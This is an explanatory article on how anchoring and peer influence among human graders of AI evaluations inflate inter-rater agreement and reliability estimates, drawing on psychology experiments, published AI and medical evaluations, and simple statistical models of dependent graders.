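# Anchoring and Peer Influence Among Human Graders of AI Evaluations

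## How people grade AI outputs and where they see other scores

Researchers evaluate an AI system by giving it tasks and scoring its answers. A program can score a multiple-choice test by comparing the system's choices with an answer key. Essays, medical advice and mathematical proofs have no such key, so a person, called a *grader*, reads them and judges how good they are. Each output the grader scores is an *item*, and the written criteria and scale for scoring it are the *rubric*. A language model used in place of a human grader is an *autograder*.

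Evaluation teams often have two or three people score the same item, because people differ and a second opinion can check the first. This check is weaker if the second grader already knows what the first one decided. *Anchoring* is the pull of a judgement towards a value seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. *Peer influence* occurs when a grader changes a score because they saw or heard another grader's judgement. Both depend on what is on the grader's screen, or who is in the room, when they enter a score.

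### One item, from answer to reported score

In an invented example, a health worker asks a chatbot how to treat a feverish two-year-old, and an evaluation team wants to know whether the answer leaves out anything important. The rubric runs from 1 (serious omissions) to 5 (none). The first grader gives the answer a 2. The second grader, who has seen only the question, the answer and the rubric, gives it a 4. Each of these is a *private score*, the score a grader gives before seeing anyone else's. The two scores also satisfy *independence*, meaning that neither depends on the other, so neither grader can have copied an error from the other. Both graders can still make the same error, for example if they learned the same outdated dose at medical school.

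The team now has to turn a 2 and a 4 into a result it can report. Settling a disagreement like this is called *adjudication*. The team can average the scores to get 3, which leaves both private scores intact, or have a third grader cast the deciding vote. It can also ask the two graders to talk, in which case each one's number becomes a *seen score* for the other. A seen score is any score or label that a grader sees before settling on their own, whether it comes from another grader, an autograder or a reference answer. After the discussion, the same chatbot answer could be reported as a 4 if the first grader gives way or a 2 if the second does.

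Now suppose the second grader sees the first grader's 2 in a shared spreadsheet before scoring, and enters a 3 instead of a 4. This raises *inter-rater agreement*, the closeness of different graders' scores on the same items. Nobody recorded the 4, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the answer and how much came from seeing the first score, even though the higher agreement looks like an improvement.

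### Which evaluations still need people

Autograders now do much of this work. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers on long-form text generation from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. All of the papers used some human grading, and half also used autograders.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, compared five ways of prompting a language model to score open-ended answers. They measured each autograder by its average distance from expert scores, scaled to be comparable across rubrics. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, usually came closest to the experts. They then compared the best version, running on GPT-4.1, with people without expertise. Three administrative assistants each scored 47 school essays, and three research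 assistants with at most introductory college biology each scored the same 48 AI-written answers to specialist biology questions.

On the essays, the autograder's error was 3 percentage points lower than the assistants' in the most cautious analysis, a statistically significant gap. On the biology answers it was 1.5 points lower, which could be chance. Dev and colleagues estimate that the autograder took less than a thousandth as much time and money. They acknowledge that six people is a tiny sample. The essays were written by school pupils, not an AI system. The models tested are also old, so the comparison may well understate how good current autograders are.

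It could not show that experts are dispensable, though, because the expert scores were the ground truth, so an autograder could match the experts but never beat them. For the biology answers, the ground truth was the average of three doctoral-level biologists' scores. When expert scores are the ground truth, any influence the experts had on one another's scores becomes part of it, which is one reason to care about how they worked.

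People therefore still check the autograders, and they grade clinical advice and long answers that take expertise to judge. Mathematical proofs are an example of such answers in capability evaluations. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), five experts scored proofs written by language models on a scale from 0 to 7. Each expert had the problem, reference solutions, a marking scheme for that problem and, optionally, an AI-generated judgement. Two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions. Where their scores differed by more than one point, they discussed their reasons.

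*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities of language models, takes its main scores from an autograder. To check the autograder, three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 100 of the same items, fifty on defence and fifty on harm. Their score sheets did not show the model's name or the autograder's score. The experts still agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, where 1 would mean identical scores. However, on the defence items two of them averaged about 62 out of 100 and the third averaged 51.

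Careful graders can disagree widely about clinical advice. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the latter half of the user's last message in medical conversations to test whether models would notice the gap. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, himself a physician, scored 50 of the replies without seeing which model had written them or what any autograder had concluded. One of the independent clinicians judged 52% of the replies suitably cautious, and the other 70%. The four autograders' figures ranged from 66% to 84%, so whether they looked lenient depended a good deal on which clinician they were compared with. If the two clinicians had compared notes first, the data might not have shown their disagreement.

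### Routes to a seen score

The simplest way for an earlier score to influence a grader is for the grader to see it, usually because of an accident of layout. Mei and colleagues prevented this in their study, in which five people coded the 284 papers, by giving each coder a separate spreadsheet. Quality checks can reintroduce the problem. One of the lead authors checked 105 papers that others had coded, and a checker who reads the existing entry before forming a view is in the same position as the second grader in the invented example.

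Reference answers are a less clear case. Without a score, a reference answer only shows the grader what a good answer contains. An attached score ("this one earned a 5") may also be good evidence of where the scale's levels lie, and a sensible grader will use it. But it can also distort the scores of answers that resemble the reference only on the surface.

An autograder's suggestion is a newer way for graders to see another score, and the proof graders had this option. If two experts open the same AI judgement, a mistake in it can affect both grades, so the grades are no longer independent even though neither expert has seen the other's score. The *FUSE* specialists avoided this by grading without seeing the autograder's scores. On one set of fifty items, the autograder scored higher than the experts by an average of 17 points on the items it classed as safe and 40 points on those it classed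 as unsafe. Showing the experts these scores would have given them a much higher number on the items classed as unsafe, where the two differed most.

Graders can also see an AI's score without anyone planning it. The main text of the RAND report describes instructions that discouraged graders from using outside resources such as web search, but an appendix describes the same graders as neither encouraged to use the internet or AI tools nor discouraged from doing so. A grader who pastes an item into a chatbot and asks for a mark sees a score that is not recorded in the data.

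Discussion differs from the other ways of seeing someone else's score because graders also hear the reasons for it. If a colleague points out a gap in a proof that the first grader missed, the first grader is right to change the score. But graders may also change a score because a colleague is more senior or more stubborn. In the proof study's discussions, the two experts had to agree on the band a solution belonged to, and on the exact score if it was fully correct or fully wrong.

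Graders can also agree because they are applying the same rubric to the same answer. The *FUSE* experts gave similar scores without seeing one another's marks or the autograder's. Shared training also brings scores closer together. The RAND essay graders scored practice essays, seeing the gold-standard score after each one, and then scored the real essays alone. Before the main proof grading, two experts scored 108 solutions separately, discussed their disagreements and refined the grading protocol. Mei and colleagues' coders trained on sample papers for three weeks before coding their own batches.

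Training like this can make all graders strict or lenient in the same way, which is a source of shared error but is different from exposure to another grader's score. The second grader's score was exposed if it would have changed had the first grader given this particular item a different score. Otherwise, their agreement came from the rubric, the training or the answer itself.

### The Rwanda ratings

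One medical evaluation had a stage in which graders scored privately and another in which they were exposed to other scores. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used questions collected from community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. It compared answers from five language models with answers from local general practitioners and nurses. Six senior doctors scored the answers for US$9.17 per question.

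The doctors worked in two groups of three, each with two evaluators and a supervisor, and each group took 262 questions. For every question, an evaluator scored six answers, five from models and one from a clinician. Each answer was scored on 11 dimensions, such as omission of important information and likelihood of harm, using a five-point scale. Each evaluator therefore gave 66 scores per question and more than 17,000 in total.

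The two evaluators first scored the six answers independently. They then met to discuss any dimension on which their scores were more than one point apart. If one had given a 2 and the other a 4, for example, at least one of them had to change their score. The methods section does not describe what the supervisor did in these meetings, which matters because a supervisor who broke ties would influence the scores differently from one who only took minutes.

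When the evaluators could not get within a point of each other, the researchers dropped the question. They dropped 18 of the 524 questions, 15 in English and 3 in Kinyarwanda. For the other 506, each answer had two scores per dimension, never more than one point apart. Rutunda and colleagues call these "two sets of independent scores". The evaluators did score independently at first, but the scores they changed through discussion were no longer independent. The final pairs are close partly because of the one-point rule.

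The methods section gives the number of questions on which discussion failed but not the number of scores it changed, so it is hard to say how much the scores moved. The description also leaves open whether the evaluators met after every question. If they did, each knew the other's habits well by the hundredth question, and even their private scores may have become more alike.

Even so, the main result remains plausible. Gemini-2, one of the two best models, outscored the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average. Discussion could have produced a gap that size only if the evaluators had repeatedly conceded in the models' favour. The order of the top two models is less certain, because Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48, and a few concessions in one direction could reverse it.

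### What published evaluations disclose

Most researchers report less than Rutunda and colleagues, who at least describe their procedure. In the sample that Mei and colleagues read, 46% of papers reported a figure for inter-rater agreement, as did 51% of the papers with more than one grader. Earlier counts were lower, but the samples differ too much to show a trend. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a 2019 review by Amidei and colleagues in which 18% of 135 papers analysed agreement, and a survey for *LongEval* (2023) found that 12 of 44 papers on long-form summarisation reported an agreement figure.

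Fewer papers explain what happened when graders disagreed, about 30% in the 2026 analysis, or 82 papers by the detailed count. Of these, 31 took a majority vote, 20 averaged the scores and 14 had graders reach a consensus. Voting and averaging can leave private scores unchanged, but reaching a consensus generally means that graders learned one another's views. About one paper in twenty therefore reports a method that probably exposed graders to one another's views. Readers cannot tell whether this happened in the 202 papers that gave no method.

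Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, so these figures probably overstate actual reporting. Their sample includes only academic papers on language generation, which excludes the safety reports that AI companies publish about their own models. Only 26 of the 284 papers dealt with safety or jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). For evaluations of chemical and biological risk, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a reporting standard under which developers describe their graders and flag disagreements relevant to the risk assessment.

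Even with agreement figures and adjudication methods, a reader needs the instructions or a picture of the screen to tell whether a grader could see another score. About half of the 284 papers included the grading guidelines, and 28% shared the interface or its code. Mei and colleagues' codebook, one of the more thorough checklists in the field, has 37 questions about how researchers ran and reported their human evaluations, but none covers whether the graders could see each other's scores.

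## Why a score that someone has seen changes their own

A grader who sees "8 out of 10" beside an item before reading the answer will probably give a score closer to 8 than she would have otherwise. Psychologists have several explanations. Some are about how people handle numbers, and apply even to a number drawn at random. Others are about how people treat one another's opinions, so it matters who gave the 8. The classic experiments used general-knowledge questions and lines drawn on cards, and none involved grading AI output.

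### Starting at the number and stopping too soon

The oldest explanation is that people start from the number they have seen and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

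The participants had watched the number come off a wheel, so they had no good reason to treat it as a hint. Even so, a 55-point difference between the starting numbers produced a 20-point difference between the estimates, or about 0.36 points for each point of difference in the starting numbers.

People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. They had time for only the first few multiplications, which give a larger result when the sequence begins with 8. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one. The right answer is 40,320, so both groups started too low and moved up too little.

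On this account, the grader starts at the 8 on her screen. She goes down to 7 for a missing warning and to 6 for a vague dose, then stops because 6 seems defensible. If she hadn't seen the 8, she might have given the answer a 4.

A later version of the theory holds that people stop adjusting at the near edge of the range of values they find acceptable. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, pointed out that this explains anchoring only if the starting number lies outside that range. They cited an experiment in which people estimated the price of a house listed at $74,900. Suggested prices between $65,900 and $83,900 all influenced the estimates, although all were believable. If 8 is already a believable score for the answer, the theory doesn't make clear why the grader would move from it, or how far.

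### Looking for what fits an 8

Strack and Mussweiler propose that the number changes what comes to mind. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river of that length and thinks of facts that fit, such as the Mississippi running most of the way down the United States. Those facts are still fresh when the person estimates the river's length.

To test this, they asked 32 students about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Some said whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. The instructions described the numbers as randomly selected. Half of the students then estimated the same dimension and half a different one, such as the gate's width. When the dimension stayed the same, the high number raised estimates by 1.75 standard deviations compared with the low one.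 When it changed, the difference was only 0.24. If the number alone had caused the effect, it should have influenced both estimates equally, so the students' thoughts about height seem to have mattered. Each condition had only eight students, though.

In a second experiment, the effect reversed when students compared one object with a number and then estimated a different object. For example, they compared the Antarctic's winter temperature with a high or low number, then estimated Hawaii's. Students who had considered the higher number gave lower estimates, apparently because they contrasted the second object with the first.

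A third experiment, with 67 students, measured response times. The students made their estimates in about a third less time after a believable number than after an absurd one, as if they already had the relevant facts in mind. But absurd numbers, such as a length of 45,000 kilometres for the river Elbe, influenced the estimates at least as much as believable ones. This is harder to explain with the theory, and people may well do some adjusting too. An experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gives the theory better support, because experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it.

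A grader who sees an 8 may therefore read the answer while asking whether it deserves an 8. She notices the correct dose and the clear layout but overlooks the missing warning. This applies the theory somewhat beyond what was tested, because the students were recalling facts and the grader has the evidence in front of her. If the theory holds here, an 8 for accuracy should affect her accuracy score more than her tone score. Seeing an 8 on a brilliant answer might even make the next, mediocre one look worse.

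### Do meaningless numbers really matter?

The basic effect replicates well. In a standard version, people estimate how many babies are born in the United States each day after seeing the number 100 or 50,000. *Ok Google*, an article on running psychology experiments through virtual assistants, notes that the large replication project Many Labs 1 reproduced the effect. In *Psychometrics Anonymous*, which used the same question with 165 people, the number they saw accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their answers. However, participants may reasonably suspect that a number in a researcher's question is a clue, and they have less reason to suspect this of a number from a wheel.

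In *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, Bornmann and Ganser (2025) ran a test much closer to grading. They asked 12,041 researchers to rate the quality of a paper they had cited, from 1 to 100. Some saw a random access code for the questionnaire, some saw the paper's real citation count, and some saw no number. Before giving a rating, those who saw a number said whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than that number. The random code had a small but statistically significant effect on the ratings, and the citation count had almost none.

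In an earlier study by the same researchers with Tekles, respondents only typed the access code, and it had no effect. The comparison question added in the later study may explain the difference. If so, a stray number in a file name should influence a grader less than a score she has to confirm or dispute. However, Strack and Mussweiler cite a 1996 experiment in which copying out pages of numbers was enough to influence later estimates. Bornmann and Ganser's respondents were also rating well-known papers they had already used in their own work. A grader reading an AI system's answer for the first time has less to go on, so a random number might influence her more.

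*Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* found that anchoring failed when decisions were real, which is hard to reconcile with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment made no difference. An uninformative number probably does have an effect, but a grader should not expect it to be as large as in the wheel of fortune experiment.

### Trusting others and wanting to fit in

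Unlike a number on a wheel, another person's score may be right, and somebody may care whether the grader agrees with it. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) placed 123 male college students, one at a time, in groups whose other members posed as participants but were working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of those rounds, compared with 0.7% for 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's.

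Individual students varied widely around the average. Of the 123 students, 24% never followed the group, and 27% followed it in at least eight of the twelve rounds. Six followed it every time, so 95% defied it at least once. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, a review of 20 recent textbooks found that none mentioned this.

Asch's students could have followed the group because they thought the others saw better or because they did not want to stand out. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these two motives the names that psychologists still use. *Informational influence* is accepting what someone else says as evidence about reality. *Normative influence* is going along with what others expect. To illustrate informational influence, they imagined someone who judges one line to be longer and then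 learns that a trusted measuring instrument gave the opposite result. The person may change their mind because they accept the measurement as evidence, since an instrument has no expectations to meet.

Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with 101 students, using 24 rigged judgements. Students who sat face to face with the group made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction, while those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons made 5.92. Some of the students behind partitions did not realise that their answers were anonymous, so a wish to fit in may still have caused some of their errors. Deutsch and Gerard nevertheless concluded that people also use others' answers as information.

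They then told another set of students behind partitions that they belonged to a team, and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. The average rose to 12.47 errors, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the fifteen students in this condition said unprompted that they had felt an obligation to the others. The group had little effect on students who first wrote their own answer on a sheet that nobody would collect. They averaged 1.67 errors face to face and 1.37 behind partitions.

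Asch's main result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found an error rate of 33% in Switzerland, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a review of 44 close replications that averaged an error rate of 25%. Some small studies found no conformity, including one with ten Japanese men and another that rewarded ten people individually for accuracy. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* describes mixed results when the task was more ambiguous than comparing lines, as most grading is.

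Paying people for correct answers can make them more likely to follow others. Franzen and Mader describe an online experiment in which 391 people answered trivia questions with the most popular answer displayed, and payment for correct answers made them choose it more often. This makes sense if they were using the popular answer as information, because someone who does not know the answer can earn more by following the crowd.

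### A random 8, an anonymous 8 and a senior colleague's 8

The explanations make different predictions about the grader, depending on where the 8 came from.

| Explanation | Random number | Anonymous grader | Senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| She adjusts too little | Moves towards 8 | Moves just as far | Moves just as far |
| She looks for what fits an 8 | Moves if she considers whether the answer is an 8 | Moves, as she is likelier to consider it | Moves, for the same reason |
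| She takes the 8 as information | Stays put | Moves as far as she trusts an ordinary grader | Moves further if she thinks the colleague is more accurate |
| She wants to fit in | Stays put | Moves little, unless she feels part of a team | Moves if the colleague will see her score |

Only the first two explanations predict that a number will affect a grader who knows it is random, so the replications with meaningless numbers favour those two. The experiments in *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* also favour them, because the numbers had strong effects regardless of what participants learned about the source's credibility. But those participants were estimating things like people's ages, and did not have to face a colleague afterwards.

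A senior colleague's score is the hardest case to interpret, because the grader may trust the colleague's judgement and also fear their displeasure. If the grader knows that the colleague will never see her score, the fear should mostly disappear while the trust remains. Researchers have long compared public with private answers for this reason. But *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that they have usually compared different groups of people, which makes small differences harder to detect.

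### How far should a grader move?

Ignoring a good colleague's score would be a mistake too. The *influence weight*, w, is the share of the distance between her private score and the seen score that a grader moves:

final score = private score + w × (seen score − private score)

If a grader would have given a 4 but sees an 8, her score depends on how much weight she gives the 8. A weight of 0 leaves her at 4, a weight of 0.5 moves her to 6, and a weight of 1 means she copies the 8. If she sees the 8 before reading the answer, she never forms a private score, so the 4 is the score she would have given if she hadn't seen the 8.

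The best weight follows from a short calculation. Assume that both scores are unbiased, meaning that neither grader is too strict or too lenient on average, and that their errors are independent. Let *s*² be the variance of the grader's own errors (their average squared size) and *t*² the variance of the other grader's. The error in her final score is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the other's. Since the errors are independent, the variance of the final error is

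V = (1 − w)²*s*² + w²*t*²

As w rises from 0, the first term shrinks and the second grows. V is smallest where its slope is zero, at −2(1 − w)*s*² + 2w*t*² = 0, which gives

w = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

The best weight is therefore her own error variance divided by the sum of both graders' error variances. If the graders are equally skilled, it is 0.5, and moving halfway cuts her error variance in half. If her errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and a senior colleague's have one of 1 point, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and she should move her score from 4 to 7.2. If the standard deviations are reversed, the best weight is 0.2 and she should move only to 4.8.

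A grader who moves her score halfway towards that of an equally good colleague is therefore doing what she should, so movement alone does not prove bias. A researcher has to know how accurate the two scores are before calling the movement bias. The wheel of fortune is an easy case because its number carries no information about the answer, so the right weight for it is zero. Tversky and Kahneman's participants behaved as if the right weight were about 0.36.

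By the same formula, a grader who gives the other score any weight between zero and twice the best weight will be more accurate than if she ignored it. If her colleague is equally skilled, anything short of copying the score helps, and copying it only replaces her errors with the colleague's. But if the best weight is 0.2, moving more than 40% of the way toward the other score makes her less accurate than if she had never seen it.

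A seen score should get less weight if it is biased and the grader does not know to correct for it. Suppose the score comes from an autograder that is 2 points too lenient on average. The square of that leniency, 4, adds to the autograder's error variance. If her error variance and the autograder's would otherwise both be 1, the best weight for her to give its score drops from 0.5 to 1/6. Two equally skilled graders who learned the same outdated dose should still weight their scores equally, but they gain less from averaging because it does not remove a mistake they both make.

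Deutsch and Gerard also argued, without the algebra, that someone who finds a judgement difficult, and knows that others find it just as difficult, has no reason to trust another person's answer more than their own. In the formula, both variances rise together and the best weight stays the same. They added that three uncertain people who agree are better evidence than one. If the three judged independently and were each as accurate as the grader, the error variance of their average would be a third of hers, and the best weight on it would be 0.75. But the people in Asch's groups answered aloud in turn, so a listener could not know whether seven matching answers were seven independent opinions or one opinion that six others had repeated.

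A grader who moves toward a score she has seen can make her own score more accurate but the team's average less accurate. Suppose one grader gives an 8 and an equally skilled second grader would give a 4. The average of their private scores is 6, and each grader's opinion counts for half of it. If the second grader sees the 8 and moves halfway, to 6, her own score becomes more accurate on average. But the team's average rises to 7, and the first grader's opinion now counts three times as much as the second's, because it also makes up half of the second grader's score. This unequal weighting makes the team's average less accurate than if the second grader had not seen the 8.

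If each grader sees the other's private score and moves halfway toward it, the average stays at 6, but the team may trust that average too much because both scores are now 6. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are more confident in predictions based on inputs that agree, even when the inputs agree because they overlap, and that this overlap makes the predictions less accurate.

A team that has both graders' private scores can give more weight to the better grader when it averages them.

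## What shared influence does to agreement, averages and missed dangers

A team that averages two graders' scores hopes their errors will partly cancel. But if the second grader has seen the first's score, part of the first grader's error ends up in both scores, and averaging cannot remove it. A simple model shows how much accuracy the team loses and why its agreement statistics improve at the same time.

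### A model with two graders

Suppose that each item has a true quality, *q*. The first grader's private score is *q* + *e*₁ and the second's is *q* + *e*₂. The errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent, average zero and have the same variance, *s*². The first grader reports the private score unchanged. The second sees it, moves a share w of the way towards it, and reports

(1 − w)(*q* + *e*₂) + w(*q* + *e*₁) = *q* + (1 − w)*e*₂ + w*e*₁

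The average of the two reports is therefore *q* plus this error:

[(1 + w)*e*₁ + (1 − w)*e*₂] / 2

Since *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent, the variance of the sum is *s*² times the sum of their squared weights:

*s*² × [(1 + w)² + (1 − w)²] / 4 = *s*² × (1 + w²) / 2

Without influence, the error variance of the two graders' average is *s*²/2, half that of a single grader. If the second grader copies the first, it stays at *s*², so the second grade does not make the average more accurate.

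The *effective number of graders* is the number of independent graders whose average would be equally accurate. The average of *n* independent graders has an error variance of *s*²/*n*, so the effective number here is 2/(1 + *w*²). If the second grader moves halfway (*w* = 0.5), the two graders are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. A weaker influence does little harm because the loss depends on the square of *w*. At *w* = 0.25, the effective number is still 1.88.

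### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

Agreement changes much faster. Suppose true quality varies across items with a variance of 1, and each grader's error also has a variance of 1. Two independent graders' scores then each have a variance of 2. They share only true quality, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 0.50.

When the second grader moves halfway toward the first grader's score, the second score takes on half of the first grader's error, which raises the covariance between the two scores to 1.5. The second score's variance falls from 2 to 1.5 because the two graders' errors partly cancel in it. The correlation becomes 1.5/√(2 × 1.5), or 0.87. Independent graders would need an error variance of about 0.15 instead of 1 to agree that well.

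Teams often turn this correlation into a figure for the *reliability* of the average. Reliability, as *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* defines it, is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. Nobody can observe true quality, so the team has to estimate reliability from agreement. The usual tool is the Spearman-Brown formula. If errors are independent, the correlation *r* between two equally good graders is the share of each score's variance that comes from quality, and 1 − *r* is the share that comes from error. Averaging two scores halves the error part, so the reliability of the average is

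*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/2] = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

For independent graders whose scores have a correlation of 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula correctly gives a reliability of 0.67 for their average. When shared influence raises the correlation to 0.87, the formula gives 0.93, but the true figure is 1/(1 + 0.625), or 0.62, because the error variance of the average is now 0.625. The formula overestimates reliability because it treats the first grader's error, which is now in both scores, as quality. *Spearman-Brown formula* (2021) explains that the calculation works because uncorrelated errors tend to cancel, whereas correlated errors systematically contaminate the scores.

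| Influence weight (w) | Effective number of graders | Correlation between graders | Reliability by the formula | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At w = 0.25, the average is almost as accurate as before, but the reported reliability rises from 0.67 to 0.82. Mild influence therefore distorts a team's estimate of its own accuracy more than it reduces that accuracy.

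Switching to coefficient alpha, another common statistic, hardly helps. It is 0.92 in the halfway case. Researchers often treat alpha as a cautious estimate of reliability, but *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* points out that it is a lower bound if no two errors are correlated, and the errors here are correlated.

Influence also hides the items that most need a second look. Suppose a team adjudicates whenever two scores are more than one point apart, and errors follow a bell curve. Independent graders in the example would differ by that much on 48% of items. If the second grader moves halfway toward the first grader's score, only 16% of items would be adjudicated, even though the average of the two scores is less accurate.

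The model assumes equally skilled graders. If the first grader is much better, the average can improve when the second grader moves towards the first one's score, as the formula for the best weight in the previous section implies. With error variances of 1 for the first grader and 4 for the second, moving halfway cuts the error variance of the average from 1.25 to 0.81. But the team could reach 0.80 by keeping the private scores independent and giving the first one 80% of the weight. Experiments on group estimates have also had mixed results. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites studies in which influence improved estimates and others in which it caused bias and herding.

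### When either grader can raise the alarm

In safety evaluations, an average often matters less than whether anyone notices a dangerous output. Suppose a team flags an output if either of two graders flags it, and each grader alone misses 20% of dangerous outputs. If their misses are independent, the team misses 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of dangerous outputs.

Now suppose the second grader copies the first grader's decision half the time and judges independently the other half. When the first grader misses a danger, the second misses it too with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. Both therefore miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of dangerous outputs, so 120 out of 1,000 get through instead of 40.

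This can't be seen in the second grader's own miss rate, which stays at 20% because copying replaces some of that grader's misses with the first grader's. The pair may look more careful because it raises fewer false alarms. If each grader wrongly flags 10% of harmless outputs, an independent pair flags 19% of them and the copying pair flags 14.5%.

Two graders can miss the same dangerous outputs without copying each other. Suppose one dangerous output in ten depends on chemistry that neither grader knows, and each grader misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but both miss the same 11% even though they work independently, and copying would raise that share.

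People who screen research papers for literature reviews face a similar problem. According to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues found that single reviewers missed 13.4% of relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. If two reviewers each missed 13.4% independently, 1.8% of relevant studies would be missed by both, so the real pairs did nearly as well as independent reviewers would.

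Breast cancer screening is a larger example of what an independent second reader can add. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms, each examined by two readers who could not see each other's decisions. The first reader's recalls, meaning decisions to call a woman back for tests, led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. If the second reader had copied half of the first reader's all-clears, screening would have missed about 41 of those 82 cancers. The drawback of the independent second reading was 530 extra recalls of women in whom screening found no cancer.

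Whether copying causes misses also depends on which decisions people copy and what happens when they disagree. Under the either-flags rule, copying a flag changes nothing because the first flag was enough, so only copied all-clears let dangers through. If disagreements go to an arbiter, copying a flag also matters, because it keeps the case from reaching the arbiter.

This seems to have happened in breast screening in England. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a cohort study of 1,119,191 women in a programme where every disagreement went to arbitration, found that second readers were more likely to recall a woman the first reader had recalled if they could see the first decision. When second readers were blinded to that decision, the odds of recall were about 8% lower, and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% without blinding. Cancer detection did not clearly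 differ. The comparison was not randomised, so blinded and unblinded readers may have differed in other ways. Earlier work cited in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found instead that blinded readers recalled more women and detected more cancers, as one would expect if unblinded readers mostly copied all-clears.

### A biased score that everyone sees

So far the first grader's errors have averaged zero. An autograder that is consistently too lenient raises the average score of the human graders who see its scores. Suppose it scores every item 2 points too high, and every human grader sees its score and moves halfway towards it. Each final score is then 1 point too high on average. In general, seeing a score with bias *b* shifts the mean by w × *b*.

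The number of graders does not appear in that expression. Adding graders cancels out more of their individual errors but does not remove the shift they all share. If their private error variance is 1, the average of 100 such graders has a standard error of 0.1 points but is still a full point too high. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same pattern in crowds. After people learn one another's estimates, their answers cluster more tightly around a biased value, which looks like agreement.

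Scoring more items does not remove the shift either if the autograder is lenient on all of them. A comparison between two AI systems may still be accurate, because an equal shift in both scores cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. The shift does not cancel if the autograder is more lenient towards one system. For instance, if the *FUSE* experts had seen their autograder's scores and moved their own halfway towards them, they would have added 8.5 points on average to the items it classed as safe and 20 to those it classed as unsafe. An experiment with model-suggested labels, described in a later section, did find inflated model scores.

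### Why more graders may add little

Showing graders an earlier score limits how much extra graders can add, even if that score is unbiased. Suppose everyone sees the first grader's score and moves halfway toward it (w = 0.5). By the same calculation as for two graders, five graders are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, ten to 3.1 and a hundred to 3.9. The first grader's error always has a weight of at least w in the average, so the average's variance never falls below w²s². The effective number of independent graders therefore can't exceed 1/w², which is 4 here.

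Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the general result that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper limits on precision "remarkably low". For *n* equally accurate graders whose errors have a correlation of ρ, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of the average as

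(*s*²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The effective number is therefore *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], which cannot exceed 1/ρ. But the same paper found that the correlation made almost no difference in data from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, because few prompts recur there.

Among autograders, the loss can be large even when none sees another's answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02%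 of the time. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may behave differently.

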